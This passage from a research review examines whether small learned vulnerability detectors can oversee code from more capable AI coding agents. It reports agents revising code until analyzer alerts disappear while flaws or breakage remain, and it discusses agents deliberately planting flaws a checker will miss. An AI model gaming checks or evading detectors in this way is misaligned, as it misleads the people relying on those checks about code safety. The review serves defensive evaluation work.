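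The highest and lowest rates conflict less than they appear to, because an application with thousands of lines needs only one flaw to count as insecure. Deng and colleagues found 0.41 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. If functions average 15 lines, that is roughly one vulnerable function in 160, or 0.6%. The true share is probably higher, because the audits will have missed some flaws and many of the lines are not in functions. Still, at 0.6%, if a detector catches 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, about 98% of its flags would be false, even though nearly all the applications are insecure.

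How often agents introduce flaws also depends on how the request is worded. Deng and colleagues recreated 70 situations in which an agent had introduced a flaw and had agents repeat the task. With a short, plain request, GPT-5.6 Terra repeated the flaw in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%, while a more detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than Terra, at 26.2%. A detector's precision measured on one team's agents may therefore not hold for another team that uses the same model.

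### Would a detector's accuracy carry over?

The best argument that a detector trained on human code would also work on AI-written code is that language models learned to program from human code. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023) argue in *The FormAI Dataset* that the flaws in AI-written code therefore come from human mistakes. They had GPT-3.5 write 112,000 C programs, and a formal verifier found flaws in 51% of them. Even a program for adding two numbers had one, since the sum can overflow. Human programmers make this mistake too, so a detector could have learned to spot it from their code.

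Improta and colleagues' measurements of style support this argument up to a point. They trained simple statistical models on each human or AI author's code to predict the next token from the previous five. The models trained on human code predicted AI-written code fairly well, while those trained on AI-written code did much worse on human code. An AI-written function should therefore look fairly ordinary to a detector trained on human functions. But no one has shown that being able to predict the next token makes a model able to recognise a missing check.

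There is most reason to doubt that graph-based detectors will work as well on AI-written code when that code is for web applications, where the language, the common flaws and the place where a flaw is visible all differ from the training data. There is less reason for doubt with C. In Wang and colleagues' retest, DeepWukong's accuracy was at least 27 percentage points lower on command injection than on some memory and integer errors. Command injection made up 1% of Semgrep's findings in human-written C code and 3% in DeepSeek-Coder's. If accuracy within each type of flaw stayed the same, that increase would lower overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

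It is unknown whether accuracy within each type stays the same. Farhad and Dass write that recent work has shown detectors may not generalise to AI-written code, but they cite PrimeVul, a dataset of human-written code. Measuring any drop in accuracy would require running one detector on human-written and AI-written versions of the same functions, with labels from exploits or careful review. Improta and colleagues have the paired functions but no such labels, and Sun and colleagues have exploits but ran no detector. Any drop could be small simply because graph-learning detectors already do so badly on human-written code from unfamiliar projects that they have little accuracy left to lose.

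## When the code's author is more capable than the checker

Graph-learning detectors are tiny compared with the models that write code. VulGNN has 1.10 million parameters, while the larger Qwen model that Lunghi and colleagues tested, which is already old, has 72 billion. Whether such a small checker can still be useful depends on how the flaw got into the code.

An agent may introduce a flaw by accident, for example by giving `copy_in` a signed length without considering negative values. It may also revise code until an alert goes away and unintentionally leave a flaw behind. Or it may add a flaw deliberately, perhaps with the check in mind.

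Flaws can arise in three ways, and evidence about how well a checker catches one kind doesn't apply to the others. Accidental flaws arise independently of the checker. When code is revised until it passes, the remaining flaws tend to be ones the checker misses, although nobody intends this. An author who deliberately adds a flaw can choose one that the checker is likely to miss.

### Accidental flaws

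Even accidental errors can be harder to catch when a more capable author makes them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers when stronger models had written them. When the same judge filtered the answers of a smaller and a larger Gemma model, the performance gap between the two shrank by 76%, largely because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove. The experiment didn't include code, and the judges were language models, so it is only indirect evidence about a detector like Devign.

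A simple selection effect could produce the same pattern with accidental vulnerabilities. Suppose a detector catches 90% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones. If an author makes 60 obvious and 40 subtle flaws, the detector catches 54 + 8 = 62 of the 100. A better author might make 10 obvious and 20 subtle flaws in the same amount of code, and the detector would catch 9 + 4 = 13 of the 30, or 43%. Recall has fallen from 62% to 43%, but the product is safer because 17 flaws reach it instead of 38.

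### Revising code until the alerts stop

A project that runs a checker may want to show the alerts to the agent so that it can repair the code without a person's help. Lunghi and colleagues tested this kind of feedback. In their Steering method, Semgrep runs after each line the model completes. When Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. It does this at most five times per program. A variant called Comment inserts the alert into the code as a comment. The researchers also tested FDSP, an older method in which the model repairs a finished program. They ran one version with Bandit's alerts and another with Semgrep's.

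Four methods and three models gave twelve comparisons on RiskyPy, whose tasks tend to trigger alerts. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only 2, according to an independent oracle, the language model GPT-5.1. These are the results for Steering, in percent of all attempts:

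| Model | Working | Working, no alerts | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 72.6 → 57.5 | 17.8 → 39.7 | 31.5 → 28.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 82.6 → 62.6 | 19.2 → 44.3 | 34.7 → 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96.3 → 82.2 | 10.0 → 57.1 | 52.5 → 64.4 |

The larger Qwen model made 219 attempts, enough to estimate the effect on a release check. Without feedback, 42 of its working programs had no alerts, and about 20 of those were insecure. With Steering, 97 had no alerts, but only 67 working programs were secure. A release check based on these analyzers would therefore have passed at least 30 insecure programs with Steering, compared with about 20 without feedback. The number of secure programs it passed would also have risen, from about 22 to as many as 67.

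Lunghi and colleagues did not judge security with the same analyzers that guided the models, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The alert count can fall by the same amount whether the model fixes the flaw, replaces the flagged code but leaves the program insecure, or breaks the program.

Broken programs account for much of the improvement. FDSP with Semgrep cut the share of flagged programs from the smaller Qwen model from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of the resulting programs had no alerts and didn't work. Ordinary tests would catch many of these. Programs that worked and no longer triggered the alert but were still insecure are a bigger worry for a release check. On RiskyPy, this happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases where a Semgrep rule had interrupted the model. These figures may be too high, because the oracle evaluated whole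 programs and the remaining flaw may have been unrelated to the alert.

On BaxBench, the models followed alerts even when doing so broke the task. The tasks require the network binding that one Semgrep rule warns against. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the required binding in 79 of 83 cases.

An application without that binding is unreachable, so both attacks and ordinary requests fail. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits could break into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that both worked and resisted the exploits also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. Even a test with real exploits can therefore mislead if it doesn't also check that the program works.

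DeepSeek did gain on RiskyPy, where Steering raised the share of working and secure programs by 11.9 percentage points. It was good at repairs that required restructuring the code. Across the benchmarks, it fixed 21 of the 33 programs that Semgrep had flagged for using `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and broke none. The two Qwen models broke about a third of theirs. However, DeepSeek did almost as well on RiskyPy without an analyzer. Asking it to criticise and revise its own programs raised the working and secure share to 63.5%, compared with 64.4% for Steering. The main advantage of the alerts was that they required fewer tokens. Steering used 1.7 times as many tokens as writing the program once, while self-criticism used 18.3 times as many.

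These experiments used rule-based analyzers, which name a rule and a line. Devign returns only a probability for the whole function, so an agent would have less to go on and might simply try different versions. Suppose the detector catches each flawed version with probability r, independently of the others, and none of the agent's changes removes the flaw. The chance that a flawed version passes within k tries is then

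1 − r^k

If a detector has 80% recall, a flawed function has a 20% chance of passing on one try and a 67% chance of passing at least once in five, assuming the flaw remains and the tries are independent. The real figure for five tries should be lower, because an agent will sometimes fix the flaw and a detector tends to give similar versions the same label. But tests that run a detector once on each function will overstate its recall in a project where agents can keep resubmitting.

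### Is checking easier than writing?

In some fields, weak checkers routinely verify the work of stronger authors. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying. This is usually called verification asymmetry.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence of a similar asymmetry in language models. Three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is easier than it sounds, because a model could match the share it had written correctly by approving every step.

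Writing can also be easier than checking. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many acceptable answers, an author needs only one, while a checker has to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The same is often true of code. An agent that writes every copying function with a `size_t` length never has to consider signed lengths, but a detector has to classify whatever code it receives, including code that is safe for an unusual reason.

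Factoring is easy to check because multiplying the factors shows whether the answer is right. Code usually comes with no evidence that it is safe. A working exploit is evidence of a flaw and a proof is evidence of safety, but Devign and ReGVD produce neither. They score a function using features learned from labelled examples, so the ease of checking factors is no reason to trust the labels they assign.

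### Blind spots and the review gap

Blain and Noiseux's results give little support to another argument for a fixed tool, that it doesn't share the author's blind spots. The six analyzers missed nearly all of the programs with proved flaws. The models that had written those programs recognised 78.7% of them on review, ranging from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large.

Blain and Noiseux call this a generation-review asymmetry because the models could identify flaws in code they had written. Adding an explicit security instruction to the same 50 prompts helped much less. It lowered the share of programs that the researchers' verifier flagged from 64.8% to 60.8%, with almost no change in memory-allocation flaws. A separate review by a capable model may therefore catch flaws even when that model wrote the code.

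The size of the gap is uncertain, because the reviewers saw no safe programs. Blain and Noiseux also compare the 78.7% with a 55.8% rate of vulnerable programs, but the 78.7% is a share of programs already known to be flawed, while the 55.8% is a share of all programs in a larger test with a partly different set of models. The experiment used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

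Blain and Noiseux suspect that the models leave out overflow checks because most C code on the internet does. A graph-learning detector works differently from a language model, but it could learn to miss the same flaws if it trains on similar human-written code. For example, if one of Big-Vul's "safe" functions contains an unguarded allocation that nobody has noticed, training teaches the detector to pass it.

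A detector is most useful to a project if it catches flaws that the agent's own review misses. Its recall on all flaws doesn't measure this, because a detector that catches half of all flaws adds nothing if the agent's review catches the same half.

### Why a proof checker can be weak and reliable

Proof checkers are the best example of simple programs that can check work by far more capable authors. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

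Checking a proof can require none of the ability needed to find it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independently written checker accepted the proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean community blog certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

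The same approach works on a small scale for the `size_t` version of `copy_in`. To prove that it never copies more than `cap` bytes, the author can supply three steps:

1. The program reaches `memcpy` only if `n > cap` is false, so n ≤ cap.
2. `n` is already a `size_t`, so passing it to `memcpy` doesn't change its value.
3. `memcpy` copies n bytes, which is at most `cap`.

The checker only has to confirm that each step follows. For the original version with signed lengths, step 2 fails because C converts −1 to a very large number. No valid proof exists, so a sound checker will reject any proof the author supplies.

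The kernel is reliable because its rules allow only valid steps, and its small size mainly helps people check that the program follows those rules. A small classifier has no rules that guarantee a correct result. Nothing prevents VulGNN from giving a vulnerable function a low score, and reading all 1.10 million of its parameters would not show which flaws it misses.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another bug, which a separately written checker did not share. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response to such bugs, which included developing a checker with a proof that it can never accept a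 false theorem. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Nobody could prove that Devign never passes a vulnerable function, because it is known to pass some.

A valid proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. For software, the statement is a specification of what the program must or must not do. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had agents prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions.

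Proofs are also becoming practical for more ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The properties are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB and in a modelled computing environment. A web function that lets any user delete any document could still meet the same specification.

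A project could use a detector to decide which changes need a proof or another resource-intensive test. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses this kind of arrangement, in which a lightweight checker's score determines whether to accept an answer, reject it or send it to a stronger checker. Its analysis starts from a calibrated score, which for a vulnerability detector would mean that 30% of the functions with a score of 0.30 are vulnerable. But calibrated scores can be useless for deciding which functions to test, as when 2% of functions are vulnerable and the detector gives every function a score of 0.02. Calibration can also fail when an agent keeps changing a function until its score is low, because the changes may lower the score without removing the flaw.

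### Deliberate flaws

A detector's accuracy on accidental flaws doesn't show that it will catch deliberate ones. A recall of 80% is an average over flaws whose authors weren't trying to evade the detector. An author trying to evade it needs only one version of the flaw that it misses, and a high average doesn't make such a version hard to find.

Learned detectors are a particular concern because edits that don't affect a program's behaviour can change their verdicts. Risse and Böhme found that these detectors rely heavily on features unrelated to the flaw. When flaws are accidental, such features cause errors more or less by chance, but an author who plans for the check can control those features. Training on altered code is an incomplete defence because it helps only with the kinds of alteration included in the training.

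The gap in capability matters more when the author inserts flaws on purpose. A more capable author makes fewer accidental mistakes, which partly makes up for the detector's lower recall. Greater capability doesn't reduce deliberate flaws in this way, and it makes the check easier to anticipate. A long record of changes without alerts wouldn't rule out deliberate flaws, because an agent that had learned to avoid the detector could produce the same record as a careful one.

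A proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's intentions. The Signal project accepts an agent's proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so even a deceptive agent would have to meet the specification. The agent could still insert a flaw that the specification doesn't rule out.

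## Static checks in use and the cost of their errors

Companies that host coding agents already check the agents' code with rule-based analyzers and language models before anyone merges or publishes it. Usually, a finding goes back to the agent or on to a reviewer and doesn't stop the change.

### What the platforms run

Since October 2025, GitHub has automatically checked the code its own agent writes. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) lists three tools: CodeQL, a comparison of new dependencies with a database of known flaws, and a search for secrets such as API keys. In June 2026 GitHub extended these checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI Codex. The checks run by default, and agents try to resolve any findings before finalizing the pull request (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*,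 2026). GitHub says the checks have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but it does not report how many changes were screened or estimate what the tools missed. Administrators can switch off individual checks, for example if CodeQL runs slowly (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026).

GitHub's *Application card* for its agents says only that they try to resolve issues, and it tells users to review and test the code before merging. When Lunghi and colleagues tested this kind of feedback with Semgrep and Bandit, alerts disappeared far more reliably than the flaws themselves.

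Findings block a merge only if the project sets that up. GitHub's *Set code scanning merge protection* describes how administrators choose a tool and the lowest severity that stops a merge. According to GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, the rule applies only if all the lines that an alert identifies are part of the proposed change. Suppose an agent adds a caller that passes an unchecked zero to `average`, the division function from the earlier example. If CodeQL attached its alert to the division, which the agent hadn't changed, the merge could go ahead.

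Vibe coding platforms check applications when users publish them. Lovable runs a background scan of 10 to 15 seconds that looks for problems such as authorization gaps and badly configured databases. The result is a pass, warnings or critical issues, and administrators can choose to block publication when there are critical issues. Lovable also runs any outside scanner the customer has connected. Replit warns that its own scan is not a complete security review and recommends combining it with code review, tests and checks of the running application.

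None of these companies mentions a graph-learning detector when describing its checks, although their products could contain one. Graphs themselves are in everyday use, since CodeQL's hand-written queries search a database that includes a program's syntax, control flow and dependences.

### A pipeline that finds and repairs flaws

In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, published in August, Surikov (2026) used an automatic pipeline in which a Claude model wrote a Python program from a short prompt. CodeQL and Bandit scanned the program while a separate language model, the validator, independently looked for flaws. The pipeline then supplemented the validator's findings with matching attack techniques, real flaws of the same type and advice on fixing them in Python. The Claude model used this information to rewrite the program, and CodeQL and Bandit scanned the result.

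Surikov compared two versions. In one, the model that made the repairs received only the validator's findings and the background. In the other, it also received the alerts from CodeQL and Bandit. Four Claude models each ran both versions ten times on 26 prompts covering nine types of weakness. The middle columns give the average number of CodeQL and Bandit findings per program:

| Model | Before repair | After, validator only | After, validator and alerts | Programs without findings at the end, with alerts (%) |
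|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 67.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 69.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 75.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 65.4 |
| All four | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 69.4 |

Findings fell by 42% without the alerts and by 57% with them. But between 15% and 22% of repairs, depending on the model and version, introduced at least one new type of finding. With the alerts, repairs added 278 new findings across 1,040 programs, or about 0.27 per program. If Surikov counted new and remaining findings in the same way, nearly half of the findings left at the end came from the repairs.

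The larger reduction is the weaker evidence, because the same two tools produced the alerts that guided the repairs and scored the results. Surikov reports no measure of whether the repaired programs still worked, and broken programs explained much of a similar drop in Lunghi and colleagues' experiments. The two tools still flagged three in ten programs after repair, so a release check that blocked every finding would have stopped those programs.

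### Devign's errors per 1,000 functions

No platform has published error rates for Devign as a release check, but a test by Zhou and colleagues allows an estimate. When they reduced the share of vulnerable functions in their test data to 10%, Devign had an accuracy of 75.56% and an F1 of 27.25% on the four projects combined.

Those two numbers are enough to work out every kind of error. Take 1,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, and let t be the number of vulnerable functions that Devign flags. An accuracy of 75.56% leaves 244.4 wrong labels, which are the misses and false alarms together. F1 can be written as

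F1 = 2t / (2t + misses + false alarms)

so that

0.2725 = 2t / (2t + 244.4)

which gives t ≈ 45.8. Devign caught about 46 of the 100 vulnerable functions and missed 54. The other 190 wrong labels were false alarms, out of 900 safe functions. Its recall was therefore 46%, its false-alarm rate 21% and its precision 19%.

Zhou and colleagues ran three static analyzers on the same data: Cppcheck, Flawfinder and a commercial tool that they don't name for legal reasons. The same calculation gives these results:

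| Detector | F1 (%) | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 100 | Safe functions flagged, of 900 | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 27.25 | 46 | 190 | 19 |
| Flawfinder | 10.41 | 8 | 52 | 14 |
| Commercial tool | 4.01 | 15 | 619 | 2 |
| Cppcheck | 2.27 | 2 | 48 | 3 |

Devign had the highest F1 score by a clear margin. It found more than five times as many vulnerable functions as Flawfinder but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. The commercial tool's results are hard to believe because it flagged 69% of safe functions and only 15% of vulnerable ones. Reversing its labels would improve its results, so there may be a mistake in the test or in the published figures.

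Devign's own rates are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. Its scores on the full data, where 47% of the functions count as vulnerable, imply a recall of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 35%. Removing vulnerable functions at random shouldn't change either rate much, yet both were far lower in the 10% test. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the drop, though a higher probability cut-off for flagging a function would lower both. At the full-data rates, Devign would catch 81 of the 100 vulnerable functions and raise about 319 false alarms.

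Results for single projects also vary. On Wireshark, Devign's scores in the 10% test imply that it caught 39 vulnerable functions and raised 45 false alarms, a precision of 46%. This is the best of the five results, but the detector had been trained on other functions from the same project.

Farhad and Dass found that 7.2% of the functions in LLMVul were vulnerable. This is the closest available base rate for AI-written code, although it depends on the votes of static tools. At that rate, 72 of 1,000 functions would be vulnerable. Devign, with a recall of 45.8% and a false-alarm rate of 21.1%, would catch 33 of them, miss 39 and raise 196 false alarms, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

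This estimate assumes that Devign makes errors as often on AI-written code as it did on Zhou and colleagues' test functions, but nobody has tested this assumption. Similar detectors did badly on unfamiliar human-written code, so the estimate probably overstates Devign's accuracy.

### Blocking a change

As a blocking check, Devign would have to pass every function in a change. If its errors were independent, a clean change of 20 functions would get through without a false alarm with a probability of

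(1 − 0.211)^20 ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. A change with one vulnerable function and 19 safe ones would get through 0.6% of the time. The project would thus stop 99.4% of these flawed changes and 99.1% of the clean ones, and being stopped would say almost nothing about whether a change was dangerous.

Errors within one change are probably not independent. If Devign gave all 20 functions the same label, 79% of clean changes would pass, compared with 1% if errors were independent. The true figure lies between the two, and no published test narrows the range. With independent errors and the 5% false-alarm rate from Wireshark, 36% of clean changes would pass, and the rate would have to be about 0.5% for 90% to pass.

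*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent handles alarms from BkCheck, its in-house analyzer, which scans each commit. A developer reviews every alarm, and a second person checks those the developer considers false. Each round takes about ten minutes, according to interviews with five employees. Of 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising business, 328 (76%) were false. The share exceeded 90% when the researchers included alarms they had dropped because the code or its context was incomplete.

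Reviewers would need 63 hours, at 20 minutes each, to clear the 190 false alarms in Devign's 10% test, in which Devign also flagged 46 vulnerable functions. Each review might well take longer than at Tencent, because BkCheck reports the kind of bug, such as division by zero, while Devign reports only that a function looks vulnerable.

Blocking makes more sense for a few narrow rules with very low false-alarm rates. A project can already do this with GitHub's severity thresholds, for example by blocking merges only for critical CodeQL alerts. Flaws outside those rules would still get through.

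### Ranking changes for review

A project whose reviewers can't read everything could use Devign to decide what to read first. Of the 236 functions it flagged in the 10% test, 46 were vulnerable, compared with about 24 expected in a random selection of the same size. Reviewers would find nearly twice as many flaws in the same time, and a false alarm would take up a few minutes of their time without delaying a release.

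The benefit disappears if nobody reviews the functions that Devign passes. Of the 764 it passed, 54 (7.1%) were vulnerable, compared with 10% of all functions before the check. That reduction is too small to justify skipping review. Sorting the flagged functions by Devign's probability might help further, but only if the flags with the highest scores are correct more often than the others, and Zhou and colleagues don't report results by score.

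OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes an agent that scans a repository commit by commit, tries to validate what it finds, and gives reviewers ranked results with evidence and suggested patches. The evidence can include a working exploit run in an isolated environment. A reviewer can check an exploit much more quickly than a bare probability.

### One signal among several

A weak detector can still be useful if the decision rests mainly on other evidence. How much a flag adds depends on the detector's recall divided by its false-alarm rate, which is how many times more often it flags vulnerable functions than safe ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that a flag gives no information. For Devign in the 10% test, the ratio is 45.8 / 21.1, or about 2.2. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by 2.2, raising a probability of 10% to 19%.

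Du and colleagues happened to test Devign and ReGVD in this role. They gave the detectors the BkCheck alarms to see which ones they would keep as real and which they would dismiss as false. They used each detector as trained on its original data, since Tencent's own labelled examples were too few for training. They also tried language models, both with a simple prompt and as part of LLM4PFA, a method in which static analysis extracts the conditions along the path to the suspected bug and a language model judges whether the program could ever satisfy them all. Some of the results:

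| Filter | Real bugs kept (%) | False alarms kept (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 61 | 66 | 0.9 |
| ReGVD | 87 | 81 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, simple prompt | 83 | 74 | 1.1 |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 88 | 6 | 15 |

Devign kept a larger share of the false alarms than of the real bugs, so it was useless for filtering alarms here. ReGVD was barely better. Devign also seems to have classified only some of the alarms, because its published scores are consistent with each other only if about 37% of the alarms were real, compared with 24% in the full set. Parser failures may be the reason. The test was hard for both detectors because BkCheck had already flagged every function and the code came from an unfamiliar company. But a detector used to recheck alarms would have to work under those conditions.

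In the last two rows, the same Claude model was nearly useless with a simple prompt but very good when static analysis supplied the path conditions. This difference matters more than the choice of model. Control flow evidently helps a great deal when a tool works out specific paths and a capable model reasons about them. With LLM4PFA, Tencent's reviewers would have read about 112 alarms instead of 433, but they would have missed 13 of the 105 real bugs. Each alarm took 17 seconds and cost 12 cents.

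### When language models dismiss alarms

Across the four language models Du and colleagues tried, LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs. In a release check, this recall, which they call high, would let through between one in eight and one in four of the real bugs the analyzer had found.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured the same trade-off with agents that can open files and run commands. It used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs labeled as safe or vulnerable. At least one of four analyzers flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best agent, SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it judged, or 22%. It dismissed only 1.1% of the programs with database query injection flaws and 2.4% of those with system command injection flaws.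 It dismissed 77% of the programs with weak encryption and 84.5% of those with weak hashing, often because it treated the alert as advice about good practice.

In Xiong and Zhang's results on CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, the filter that recognised the most false alarms also dismissed the largest share of real vulnerabilities. This filter, the OpenHands agent running GPT-5, recognised 93.3% of the false alarms, according to the abstract. The full results imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities. With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands recognised 68% of the false alarms and dismissed 2 of 19 real vulnerabilities.

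The most encouraging result comes from C and C++ code newer than the model's training data. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only 1 of 28 real findings. Given a single prompt, the same model recognised 8 of the 22. Adding every file the agent had opened to that prompt left the count at 8, so the agent's advantage came from searching step by step, not just from having more code to read. The test covered only 50 alerts from five projects, so the true error rates could be quite different.

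Xiong and Zhang conclude that agents shouldn't dismiss alerts automatically. GitLab, another code-hosting platform, takes this approach in a feature it made generally available in March (GitLab, 2026). According to GitLab's *Detect false positives automatically*, a language model estimates how likely each critical or high-severity alert is to be false and explains why, but only a person can dismiss the alert, and they must add a comment. The feature normally runs after a scan of the project's main branch, so it mostly helps teams work through alerts about code they have already merged.

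### False assurances

Another risk arises when a language model reviews code alongside an analyzer's results. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) showed vulnerable functions and their fixed versions to eleven model configurations, with notes from an analyzer that were sometimes false. Some false notes described a missing check as present, and others described the check added by the fix as missing.

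The false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, within the margin of error. Telling models in the prompt to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having one model verify each note in a separate step regained 12 points under false assurances, but a second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

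A graph-learning detector would give the reviewing model many false assurances. In the 10% test, Devign would have labeled 54 of 100 vulnerable functions safe. Liu and Gao's numbers may not apply to labels for whole functions, because their notes made specific claims about single operations. But they cite another study in which labeling functions "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", with the labels coming from an automated analysis, swayed all eight models tested.

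OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) raises a similar concern. It argues that starting the company's security agent from an analyzer's report would draw the agent towards places the analyzer has already looked and pass on the analyzer's assumptions about which checks work. OpenAI sells the agent, but Liu and Gao's experiment supports the second point. An analyzer's report can still be a reasonable starting point if a model checks each alert. In OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), an example workflow from August, Semgrep and Bandit scan the code first, and agents then investigate every finding before anyone asks for a fix. This gives the agents alarms to check, a kind of evidence that Liu and Gao's models handled well, but it doesn't address flaws that both scanners miss.
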